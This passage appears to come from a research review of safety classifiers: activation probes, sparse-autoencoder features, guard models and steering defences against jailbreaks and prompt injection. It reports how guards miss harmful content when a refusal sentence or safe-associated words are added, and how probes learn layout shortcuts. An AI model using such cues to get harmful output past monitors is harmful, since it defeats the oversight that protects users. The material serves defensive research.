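These errors are false alarms, but a probe that relies on the phrasing of its training attacks would probably also miss attacks phrased differently, and the low detection rates on new datasets are consistent with that. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in every dataset tried. A model can evidently work out whether a prompt is harmful when asked, even if a probe that reads its activations before the question cannot.

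That suggests asking the model to classify the prompt before reading the probe. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, did this by adding a short instruction after the prompt and reading the activation at the end of the instruction. They tested three models on 13 benchmarks, again holding out whole datasets, and AUC rose by up to about 4 points on average. Oddly, on two of the models, asking for a choice between the meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the instruction did not need to mention harm. The gain was small on the third model, whose AUC was already high, and David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap between familiar and new datasets.

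A detector can also learn patterns in how a conversation is laid out, such as the position and length of its text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes that monitor an AI agent while it reads emails and files. These probes are usually trained to distinguish the moments just after the agent has read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. In the simulated conversations that researchers use, injections arrive at predictable points and make the text longer. A classifier that used only seven position and length features, with no access to the model, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

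To take this cue away, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. The standard probes wrongly flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins. They then trained new probes on data that also included clean twins and harmless notices formatted like attacks. In applications included in the training data, the new probes flagged only 17% of the twins and still caught 96% of attacks written as plain text. In new applications, they flagged 6% of the twins, but at the default threshold they caught only 58% of the plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probes. The threshold was partly responsible for the missed attacks, because the new probes gave lower scores overall in new applications but were better than the standard probes at ranking these attacks above their twins.

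### What sparse autoencoders add

Neither the word counts nor the clean twins required an SAE, but an early trial at Anthropic gave encouraging results for SAEs. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary experiments in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They compared classifiers that used SAE features with classifiers that used raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. When they took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, the features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on synthetic test prompts, but slightly worse on a set labelled "human". The difference was clearest on synthetic prompts translated into other languages and encodings, where the features reached an AUC of 0.96 and the raw activations 0.90.

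Reading the features also revealed a flaw in the training data. The classifier gave a large negative coefficient, meaning "harmless", to a feature that responded to instructions about academic formatting. Such instructions don't affect whether a request is dangerous, but in the synthetic data they occurred mostly in harmless prompts. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, it scored worse on most of the test sets, presumably because those sets shared the pattern. Someone choosing between the two classifiers by these scores would therefore have favoured the one that used the shortcut.

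Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) checked in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* whether the accuracy advantage holds more widely. They collected 113 classification tasks, from recognising basketball players' names to judging grammar. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score, first from five ordinary methods applied to raw activations, then from those five plus SAE probes. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should improve the final test scores. With SAE probes available, they picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when training data was scarce or labels were unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when labels were noisy.

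SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression on shifted data, where Anthropic had seen the largest benefit. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but fell to 0.64 on French prompts because it didn't respond to the French phrase. Anthropic's result came from a single subject area, and Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that its baseline was also too weak. Taking the maximum over the whole prompt suits SAE features but not raw activations, whose individual numbers have no meaning on their own. SAE probes that took this maximum won on 19.6% of tasks against ordinary last-token probes, and on 8.7% against a baseline that learned how to combine tokens.

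The attack-detection results are more mixed. On Llama, Fomin's SAE probe had an AUC of 0.838 on held-out datasets, compared with 0.912 for the raw probe. On Gemma, the SAE probe was more accurate, at 76.2% against 68.3%. So SAE probes are not always worse, but having readable features is not a good reason to expect them to generalise better.

SAE features might still be worth using to find flaws in data. Kantamneni and colleagues used them to find that, in a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI text more often ended in a full stop, and that many sentences labelled grammatical in a well-known grammar dataset were not. But they could then find both flaws with ordinary logistic regression. For the full stops, they ran the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

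An interpretability team at Google DeepMind had a similar experience with harmful prompts. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that a plain linear probe reached an AUC of about 0.999 on new datasets and new jailbreaks, while probes built on a few SAE features did worse. The linear probe's result is far better than any in Fomin's study, probably for two reasons. The team trained on HarmBench and tested partly on AdvBench, the pair whose similarity had helped Fomin's probe. It had also used an SAE to clean the training data first. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was one that responded to question marks. The researchers doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone unless they had read the data by hand, though they conceded that the method of Kantamneni and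 colleagues might have found it.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a way to reconcile these results. In the tasks where SAEs lose, the researcher names a concept in advance and wants the best detector for it. SAEs have an advantage when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for and wants a list of candidates. The question marks are an example, since nobody had thought to build a probe for punctuation. A linear probe can be inspected too, but it mixes everything it has learned into a single direction, whereas an SAE splits this into separate features, often with ready-made descriptions. These descriptions can be wrong. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly.

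Someone looking for misses can therefore use an SAE mainly to guess what a classifier relies on, and use the retention score to help decide which guesses to check first. Fomin also used the retention score to explain individual decisions, multiplying each feature's contribution to a prompt's score by the feature's retention. This changed the 20 most important features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. No one has yet tested whether people find the new explanations more useful, and Fomin did not write test prompts around the shortcuts to see which attacks they cause the detector to miss.

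## Guard models that take a refusal as proof of safety

Guard models can also learn shortcuts from their training labels, and researchers have measured how many harmful texts guards miss because of one such shortcut. It probably comes from a gap in the training data. WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guards, contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "harmless". In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) suspected that guards trained on such data learn to treat refusal language as a sign that the whole response is safe.

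The labels may well be correct, since a response that only refuses does no harm. Among the responses that don't refuse, 78% are harmful, but no response in the dataset contains both a refusal and harmful content. A guard can therefore label every refusal in the training data correctly without considering the rest of the response. GR-Train, another dataset that Feng and colleagues audited, has only 114 counterexamples among 19,750 refusals.

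How the data was made helps explain the gap. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, sent prompts to several language models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the responses, and the researchers re-sorted those that didn't match the instruction. This produces clear refusals and clear compliance but few mixtures. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to write some harder cases, mostly responses that comply but add caveats or warnings. Even so, Feng and colleagues found no case where a refusal of a harmful prompt was itself labelled "harmful".

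### Measuring the failures

To test their suspicion, Feng and colleagues took harmful responses from test sets and added a sentence of refusal to each. They changed nothing else, so the harmful content was still there and the correct label was still "harmful". They then computed a detection failure rate for each guard:

$$\text{DFR} = \frac{1}{|D_H|}\sum_{x \in D_H}\max_{p}\, I_p(x)$$

Here $D_H$ is the set of harmful responses and *p* stands for one of three refusal sentences. $I_p(x)$ is 1 if the guard labels response *x* harmful on its own but harmless once *p* is added, and 0 otherwise. A response therefore counts as a failure if any of the three sentences changes its label. Harmful responses that the guard missed from the start don't count as failures, so the rate can't exceed the share it originally caught.

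As a control, the researchers computed the same rate with three sentences that don't express a refusal. They tested nine guards from six families on the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies WildGuardMix.

| Guard | Training data | Failure rate with refusals | Failure rate with control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
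| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2.0 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | based on Aegis2.0 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard had the highest failure rate and the lowest control rate, so the refusals must have caused nearly all its failures. It had initially caught only 67.38% of the harmful responses, which means the refusals turned more than half of its correct detections into misses. Its failure rate was even higher on the Aegis2.0 test set, at 54.82%.

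The two Nemotron guards failed about 5% of the time, not much more often than with the control sentences. Their training data comes from *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), which added 5,200 synthetic responses that avoid engaging with harmful prompts. Some refuse outright, while others explain the possible consequences, offer a different kind of help or steer the conversation to a safer topic. Feng and colleagues consider the low failure rates consistent with their explanation, because these guards were trained on a wider range of harmless responses.

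However, this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Ghosh and colleagues also label refusals safe. Their additions teach a guard that a harmless response need not be a plain refusal, but not that a response containing a refusal can still be harmful. The guards also differ in their underlying models, prompts and labeling methods. Feng and colleagues did not run the cleaner test of training the same guard twice, once with harmful responses that contain refusals and once without them.

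Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. Three of the families include a small and a large version, which Feng and colleagues compared on two test sets with three ways of adding the sentences. The smaller version had the higher failure rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by about 6 to 7 points on average in each family.

However, results from Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, suggest that using a larger model is not a reliable fix. They asked 11 general-purpose language models which of two responses was safer. The responses were identical except that one also contained an apology, so the right answer was a tie. Most of the models favoured the version with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. The larger Llama 3 model was more biased than the smaller one. The larger Command R model was nearly unaffected, while the smaller one preferred the version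 without the apology. These are older models, and comparing two responses is a different task from labelling one.

WildGuard seems to respond to something close to the concept of a refusal, rather than to particular words. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding fragments of the refusal sentences. The guard failed more often when the fragments expressed a refusal more completely, and a fragment that expressed no refusal caused no failures.

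Five of the guards also label whether a response is a refusal. If they labeled a response harmless because they had classified it as a refusal, both labels should change together, but often they didn't. When an added sentence changed the harm label, the refusal label also changed in 18.6% of cases on the larger Qwen3Guard and in 65.5% on the smaller GuardReasoner, with the other guards in between. The added sentence can evidently affect the harm label without making the guard classify the response as a refusal.

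Newer classifiers vary just as widely. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added a fixed text containing a refusal to 300 harmful responses and had eight automatic judges label them. Of the labels that were originally correct, the addition changed 8.3% for Meta's Llama Guard 4 but only 0.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. When the researchers repeated the test three times, nearly all of Llama Guard 4's errors recurred every time, so rerunning the guard would have corrected few of them.

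GPT-4o-mini, a general chat model instructed to act as a judge, had the highest rate among the language models, at 19.9%. A shorter instruction to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content cut the rate to 1.7%. The model was the same both times, so it must have been able to recognise most of the harmful content it had passed before. The added text contained more than a refusal, so Zhou and colleagues can't tell how much of the effect was due to the refusal.

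### Switching off the shortcut

An instruction can't repair a guard that follows a fixed format, so Feng and colleagues looked for the components responsible. They adapted a method from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which had used it to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger trained into a model to make it produce an attacker's chosen output. *SafeSeek* cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0.4% by switching off 0.42% of the model's units.

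The method gives each attention head and each neuron in the guard a gate that is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). A value that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the method instead trains a number *t* for each gate. The gate is on if σ(*t*) exceeds 0.5, and the method treats the gate as σ(*t*) when computing gradients.

A set of gates, or mask, *M* splits the guard into two networks. One, $G_M$, uses only the components that are on, and the other, $G_{1-M}$, uses only those that are off. Training adjusts the gates to minimise

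$$L = \lambda_1\, \text{CE}\big(G_M(x),\, y\big) + \lambda_2\, \text{CE}\big(G_{1-M}(x'),\, y'\big) + \gamma\, S(M),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when a network gives the target answer a high probability.

- In the $\lambda_1$ term, *x* is an ordinary response and *y* is the original guard's answer to it. The components that stay on must reproduce the guard's normal behaviour.
- In the $\lambda_2$ term, *x′* is a harmful response with a refusal that misled the guard, and *y′* is the guard's mistaken answer. The components that are off must reproduce the mistake by themselves.
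- *S(M)* measures the share of components that are off, so the γ term keeps this share small.

For most guards, the researchers used 300 responses on which a refusal had misled the guard and 150 ordinary responses, half of them refusals. For the GuardReasoner models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, they instead compared two versions of the same response, one with an added sentence that misled the guard and one with an added sentence that didn't. They then permanently set to zero the components that were off at the end of the procedure. They did not retrain the guard's weights, and the repaired guard needs no extra computation.

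Feng and colleagues repaired seven guards in this way, leaving out the two Nemotron models because they had little to repair. The masks switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. On WildGuardTest, the mean failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard's fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The repair worked least well on the two GuardReasoner models, which still failed on 11.70% and 8.51% of the harmful responses.

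The masks also lowered the mean rate on BeaverTails, a dataset not used to train them, from 17.00% to 4.00%. They also reduced failures when the refusals appeared in different places in the response than in training. But the researchers tested the repaired guards with the same three refusal sentences they had used in training, so the results don't show how well the repair works for refusals worded differently.

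A low failure rate is not enough to show that a repair worked, because a guard that labels everything harmless would have a failure rate of zero. Masking only neurons in WildGuard reduced the failure rate to zero, but the guard then caught just 30.14% of ordinary harmful responses, down from 67.38%. Masking only attention heads did little damage but left the failure rate at 16.01%. The combined mask avoided both problems, and WildGuard then caught 71.99% of ordinary harmful responses.

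A guard that labels more responses harmful overall will also have fewer failures, but more false alarms. This seems to explain part of the improvement on some guards. LlamaGuard3-1B caught 77.30% of harmful responses after masking, up from 64.18%, but its F1 score, which falls when either misses or false alarms increase, dropped from 66.79% to 65.27%. These figures imply that the share of its flags that were correct fell from about 70% to about 56%. Averaged over all seven guards, F1 fell only slightly, from 75.26% to 74.96%. Feng and colleagues did not compare their masks with a lower threshold, with retraining, or with masks that switch off the same number of components at random. Any of these comparisons would have shown more clearly how much of the gain came from removing this shortcut.

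After masking, the five guards that label refusals still recognised an average of 96.89% of genuine refusals, down from 98.88%. WildGuard had the largest drop, from 98.01% to 93.12%. The share of harmful responses that the guards mislabelled as refusals because of an added sentence fell from 25.27% to 7.66%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the shortcut and the recognition of refusals depend on partly separate components. This would fit with evidence that chat models represent harm and refusal separately. However, the researchers trained the masks to preserve the guard's answers on genuine refusals, so it is less surprising that those answers were preserved. The result shows that a guard can still recognise most refusals without the masked components. It doesn't show that the guard has two distinct mechanisms, or what the masked components compute. The researchers found components that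 affect the error, but they did not examine which texts activate them and so did not identify a feature with a recognisable meaning.

Researchers suspected this flaw from the training labels and confirmed it by adding sentences to responses. Only after that did they examine the guard's internal components, which helped them explain and reduce the flaw. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (ICML 2026) came closer to predicting weaknesses from a model's internals. Interpretable neurons in four small classifiers pointed to weaknesses that safety monitors about ten times larger also had.

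### Keywords in prompts

Guards that label prompts have a similar problem with individual words. So do the linear probes in *The Illusion of Intent*, which mostly failed once researchers removed the telltale vocabulary. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) looked for words strongly associated with one label in a guard's training data, and found that many were everyday words with no bearing on harm. Training prompts are often synthetic, and the safe ones tend to differ in grammar from the harmful ones, so even function words can predict the label.

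The researchers tested whether two guards, WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, rely on these words. They arranged words associated with harmful prompts in random order to make meaningless text that a guard should label safe. As they used more of these words, both guards generally raised more false alarms than on random words.

They also added words associated with safe prompts to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench. With up to 100 added words, WildGuard missed as many as 20 of the prompts and NemoGuard 135, more than three times the roughly 5 and 40 expected from their usual detection rates on OR-Bench. WildGuard still caught 97% of the prompts, so the added words were far less effective against it than refusals had been. The two guards that resisted the refusal shortcut were trained on data from the AEGIS2.0 project, which also produced NemoGuard. More varied responses in the training data may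 protect a guard against one shortcut but not another.

Keywords might also explain why a guard does well on one benchmark and poorly on another. WildGuard's flags were correct 98.4% of the time in XSTest but 39.9% of the time in OR-Bench. In WildGuard's training data, words associated with the safe label make up 33.0% of the words in safe prompts. The figure is similar in XSTest (29.4%) but much lower in OR-Bench (14.6%). The comparison is only suggestive, because the share of correct flags also depends on how many of a benchmark's prompts are harmful.

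To see what would happen if WildGuard relied less on keywords, Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt. Shuffling destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, so the guard's score on the shuffled prompt gives an estimate of their influence. They subtracted part of this score from the original one:

$$f_{\text{corrected}}(x) = f(x) - \alpha\,\lambda\, f(\text{shuffled } x)$$

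Here *f* is the guard's raw score, λ depends on the proportion of keywords in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. The researchers corrected separately for words associated with harm and words associated with safety, and averaged the results over six benchmarks.

| Correction at full strength (α = 1) | Harmful prompts caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% |
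| For words associated with harm | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| For words associated with safety | 95.0% | 65.1% |

Each correction reduced one kind of error and increased the other, much as moving the threshold would. Correcting for harmful-associated words made a larger share of the flags correct but raised the miss rate from 6.4% to 13.7%. The best setting raised the average F1 score only from 79.6% to 80.8%.

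The reason is that keywords also contribute to many correct decisions. A guard that recognises some harmful prompts mainly by their vocabulary will miss them once that vocabulary counts for less, unless it has learned to use a better signal. Tasawong and colleagues therefore argue that training must both reduce shortcuts and teach guards to use a prompt's meaning and intent. They studied only prompts, so this trade-off may not apply equally to the refusal shortcut, where most of the masked guards lost little accuracy.

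Some developers have tried to teach this during training. The guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) learned from pairs of prompts that share a topic and much of their alarming vocabulary but have opposite intents. Because the vocabulary barely predicts the label, the guard has to rely on the intent. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a method for training guards to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same response, without new human labels. Neither approach directly fills the gap in WildGuardMix. The matched prompts don't include examples of harmful responses that contain a refusal, and adding a refusal to a response is not a paraphrase. Filling the gap would take training examples that contain both a refusal and harmful content, labeled "harmful".

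## Repairing classifiers with examples aimed at their gaps

Feng and colleagues suspected that a classifier's training data lacked mixtures of refusal and harmful content, and confirmed it by checking the labels. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, developed a way to look for gaps without first suspecting a particular one. They list the SAE features relevant to a task, find the ones that the training data never activates, and have a language model write texts that activate them.

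### Feature activation coverage

Li and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each feature, they collected the ten passages that activated it most strongly, and GPT-4o-mini summarised the passages and judged whether the feature was relevant to the task. For toxicity detection, the relevant features included one for questions about whom to rob and one for requests for help cheating in an exam. A feature that responded to the word "According" was irrelevant. Two people checked a sample of the features that GPT-4o-mini had called relevant to toxicity, and both agreed with it on 84%.

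A feature counts as active in a text if its strength exceeds a threshold δ on at least one token. Let $F_{\text{ref}}$ be the relevant features that are active somewhere in a large reference collection, and $F_{\text{train}}$ the ones among them that are also active somewhere in the training data. Feature activation coverage is

$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{train}}|}{|F_{\text{ref}}|}$$

Suppose the reference collection activates five relevant features, and their highest strengths in the training data are 6.1 for threats, 4.0 for slurs, 2.5 for drug dealing, 0 for theft and 0.4 for cheating. With δ = 1, the training data covers the first three, so FAC is 3/5, or 60%. Adding a text that reaches 3.2 on the theft feature raises FAC to 80%, but adding one that reaches only 0.7 on the cheating feature has no effect because 0.7 is below δ.

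A feature missing from a classifier's training data is only weak evidence of a blind spot, because a classifier trained on threats and drug dealing may still recognise a question about theft. A better test is whether adding examples with that feature improves the classifier's labels on new prompts.

For toxicity detection, the researchers used 8,637 examples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants, as the reference collection and found 214 missing features. The simplest way to cover them is one-step writing, in which a language model writes a text to match a description of each feature. But a text can fit the description without activating the feature, because the description only summarises ten passages.

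In two-step writing, the language model first writes a few candidates from the description, and the SAE measures how strongly each one activates the feature. The researchers then show the model a strong candidate and a weak one as examples, have it write more texts, and keep those whose activation exceeds the threshold δ. With δ = 0, the two-step texts activated 81.8% of the features they were meant to cover, compared with 69.6% for one-step texts. With δ = 2, the figures fell to 40.7% and 31.8%, which means many of the covered features were only weakly active.

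### Results on toxic prompts

Li and colleagues kept 200 of the texts and trained a Llama-based toxicity classifier on them. They tested it on ToxicChat, a set of 2,853 real user prompts, of which 7.33% are toxic. They measured AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flags that are correct) against recall (the share of toxic prompts caught). Random guessing would score about 7%.

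They trained the classifier in two ways. In the first, they froze Llama and trained only a final layer, which makes the classifier a linear probe. In the second, they also adapted the rest of the network with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

| Training data | AUPRC, final layer only | AUPRC, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.97% | 38.97% |
| Full human-labelled dataset | 44.31% | 49.59% |
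| Best other method of writing texts | 45.43% | 58.83% |
| Texts for missing features | 49.12% | 62.60% |

The paper lists the same baseline for both kinds of training, so the 23.6-point gain with LoRA may partly come from adapting more of the network. The comparison with other writing methods is fairer because each supplied the same number of texts, and it showed an advantage of about 4 points.

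The human-labelled data did surprisingly badly for its size. Its safe prompts came from one part of HH-RLHF and its toxic prompts from another, and the same kind of split lets attack detectors learn where a prompt came from. Li and colleagues didn't test for this shortcut, but it might explain why a few hundred well-chosen texts did better.

They also varied how many of the missing features the new texts covered, training only the final layer. AUPRC was 45.60% when the texts covered 30% of the features, 46.62% at 60%, and 49.12% at 100%, with the result for 90% between the last two. Each increase in coverage raised AUPRC, but the first 30% of the features produced about two-thirds of the total gain over the baseline.

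The score still rose with feature coverage when the researchers used 200 training texts at every level, so extra texts alone don't explain the increase. At a given level of coverage, using 200 texts was only slightly better than using one text per feature.

### Whether the features matter

The texts might still have helped only because they were varied. Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing what to write about, using LoRA and the same number of texts for each. AUPRC was 45.57% with texts written for underrepresented clusters of raw activations, 50.61% with texts for randomly chosen SAE features, and 62.60% with texts for the missing relevant features.

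Random features, the most informative control, account for about half of the gain over the baseline, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the right gaps. The other 12 points come from choosing features that are both relevant to toxicity and missing from the data. Random features may lack either property, so the comparison can't show which one matters. A control using relevant features that the data already covered would separate their effects.

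Across the datasets the researchers compared, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with AUPRC, while a standard measure of varied vocabulary had one of −0.58, so varied wording doesn't seem to explain the gain. The descriptions also mattered, since AUPRC fell from 62.60% to 58.85% when the researchers swapped 20% of them for descriptions of other features.

The same texts also improved classifiers built on other models, although the researchers had found the gaps using Llama's features. With only the final layer trained, AUPRC rose from 27.66% to 47.23% on Mistral-7B and from 51.44% to 68.20% on Qwen2-7B. The gaps were evidently not unique to Llama, so guard developers might be able to use a dictionary trained on a different model.

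All these scores are averages over the whole test set, so they don't show whether the prompts the classifier learned to catch are the ones that activate the missing features, as they should be if the method works as intended.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

An earlier project relied on people to find the gaps. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes a classifier that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built to reject any story continuation in which a character is injured. The researchers chose this task as a harmless stand-in for settings where a single miss could be catastrophic.

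The researchers trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets based on fan fiction. Contractors then wrote snippets describing injuries that it missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce more examples. In the last round, the contractors used software that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The software used the classifier's gradients to choose which words to highlight, so it drew on the classifier's internals, though not on features with a recognisable meaning.

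After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier on the new examples. They removed an equal number of the original snippets so that any improvement would come from better data rather than more of it. Then they measured how long contractors took to find another miss. Between the first and last versions of the classifier, the average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the software and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

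Performance on ordinary stories stayed the same. The first and last versions of the classifier each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a random test set and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. A chatbot's users would not accept so many false alarms, but here the story generator could produce another snippet after a rejection, and raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

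Random testing is an expensive way to find misses because they are so rare in ordinary text. Redwood Research estimated that labelling random samples until a miss turned up would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the software could find one for about $8. Deliberate searching accounted for most of that saving, since contractors without the software took only about one and a half times as long.

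The team later wrote in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that they had fallen well short of their aim, a filter that never let an injury through, and that their first announcement had been too positive. Retraining had not reduced the miss rate on random samples, and the classifier still missed some blatant injuries. They suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise features distinctive of the contractors' examples. If so, it had learned another shortcut, based on where a text came from.

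They also thought they had retrained too rarely. Many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it, and more frequent updates would have forced them to look for others. A list of missing features might reduce this repetition, because each new text would target a different feature.

The objection about telltale signs applies less to Li and colleagues' result. Real users wrote the test prompts, so recognising the style of the synthetic texts would not have helped the classifier much. But an average score on ToxicChat is weak evidence of how hard it is to find the next miss, which Redwood measured directly.

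### Adjusting features while the model runs

Researchers have also tried to repair a model's own refusal without retraining it. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, they ran the model with the SAE features that drive refusal strengthened. The model resisted more jailbreaks, both in single messages and over several turns, but did worse on several general benchmarks, even on safe inputs unrelated to refusal. The researchers concluded that these features may be entangled with the model's general abilities.

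Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, chose the features differently. They ran each harmful request through the model twice, once alone and once inside a jailbreak, and compared feature strengths on the words of the request itself. Those words are identical both times, so any difference must come from the context. For each feature *i* they computed the average difference over *N* pairs,

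$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\bar f_i^{\,\text{alone}}(n) - \bar f_i^{\,\text{jailbreak}}(n)\right),$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's mean strength over the words of the request. A statistical test picked out the features that shifted consistently. While the model runs, the defence changes each selected feature from $f_i$ to $f_i + \alpha\Delta_i$, where α sets how strong the correction is. If a feature averages 3 when the request stands alone and 1 inside a jailbreak, then $\Delta_i$ = 2, and with α = 1 the defence adds 2 to it.

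Assogba and colleagues tested this on four models (two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and 13 types of attack. They selected the features using five of these types and held out the other eight to test whether the defence worked on unfamiliar attacks. For comparison, they shifted raw activations by a difference of means, without an SAE. The SAE version balanced safety and ordinary performance better on all four models, and it also had an advantage on the held-out attacks.

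As the defence made the models safer, they followed ordinary instructions less well, in a roughly linear trade-off. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed on three of the four models, so the damage was narrower than in the earlier work on refusal. The difference may come from how the researchers chose the features and how many they used. Effective protection often took tens to hundreds of features, while earlier attempts at steering with SAEs had used only a handful.

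Using an SAE was not enough. On Llama, when the researchers dropped both the comparison of matching words and the statistical test, the model became safe but nearly useless. Matching the words without an SAE didn't work either. The SAE is used to find a better correction vector. Once the researchers have chosen the features and α, the whole correction amounts to adding this fixed vector to the activation, so the SAE needn't run when the model is in use.

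### When internals beat text

The value of such methods also depends on how they compare with ordinary safety training and with guards that read only text. *When Do Model Internals Help* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) made both comparisons under matched conditions.

They first compared DPO with three ways of steering activations, using the same number of training examples for each. Averaged over three models, one type of jailbreak succeeded 41.1% of the time with no added protection, 30.8% with the best steering method and 2.7% after DPO. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 20.5% to 27.7% with DPO and to 28.1% with the best steering method. Steering was competitive only with few, high-quality training examples. None of the three steering methods used SAE features, so the comparison doesn't cover the defence of Assogba and colleagues. In their study, however, one form of safety training also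 reached higher peak safety than that defence on three of the four models.

Next, they compared four probes on Qwen2.5-32B with two text-only guards. All of them scored the model's complete answers and monitored answers as the model wrote them. The table shows the two strongest probes, one that averages the activations over the whole text and one that uses a rolling window.

| Classifier | AUC on complete answers | Harmful answers caught during writing | Harmless answers flagged during writing |
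|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Guard fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% |

The guards ranked complete answers slightly better. While answers were still being written, Qwen3Guard caught the largest number of harmful ones and flagged them earliest, while the rolling probe had the fewest false alarms. The largest difference was in computation, with Qwen3Guard needing about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe.

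A probe can also make up for weakened safety training. After Guan and colleagues fine-tuned a DPO-trained model on harmless data, two types of jailbreak succeeded 50.0% of the time on average. Blocking the answers that a probe flagged cut this to 4.2% and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 10.8% to 12.4%. Text-only guards could trigger the blocking too, so the benefit didn't depend on internal representations. The probe also didn't save compute in this experiment, because the researchers had to run each conversation through a second, larger model to get the activations. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

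Anthropic has tested its classifiers against such attackers. The first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which read only text, added about 23% to the cost of running the model. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of the guarded model. The training labels describe whole conversations, but the probe has to give a score after each token, and a conversation that ends in harm may begin innocently. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave each position *t* in the text the weight

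$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

in the training loss. Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score, and τ is a constant that controls how far the highest scores dominate. Positions with low scores hardly count, so training doesn't penalise the probe for treating an innocent opening as harmless.

The probe did almost as well as the guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the guard worked better than using either alone or combining two guards, probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the guard's than two guards' scores were with each other.

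In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the guard, and the system combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{guard}}$$

Cunningham and colleagues compared this with three systems that use only text. They had people try to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and counted an attack as a serious failure of the system if it succeeded on more than five of them.

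| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Single guard that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard combined | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

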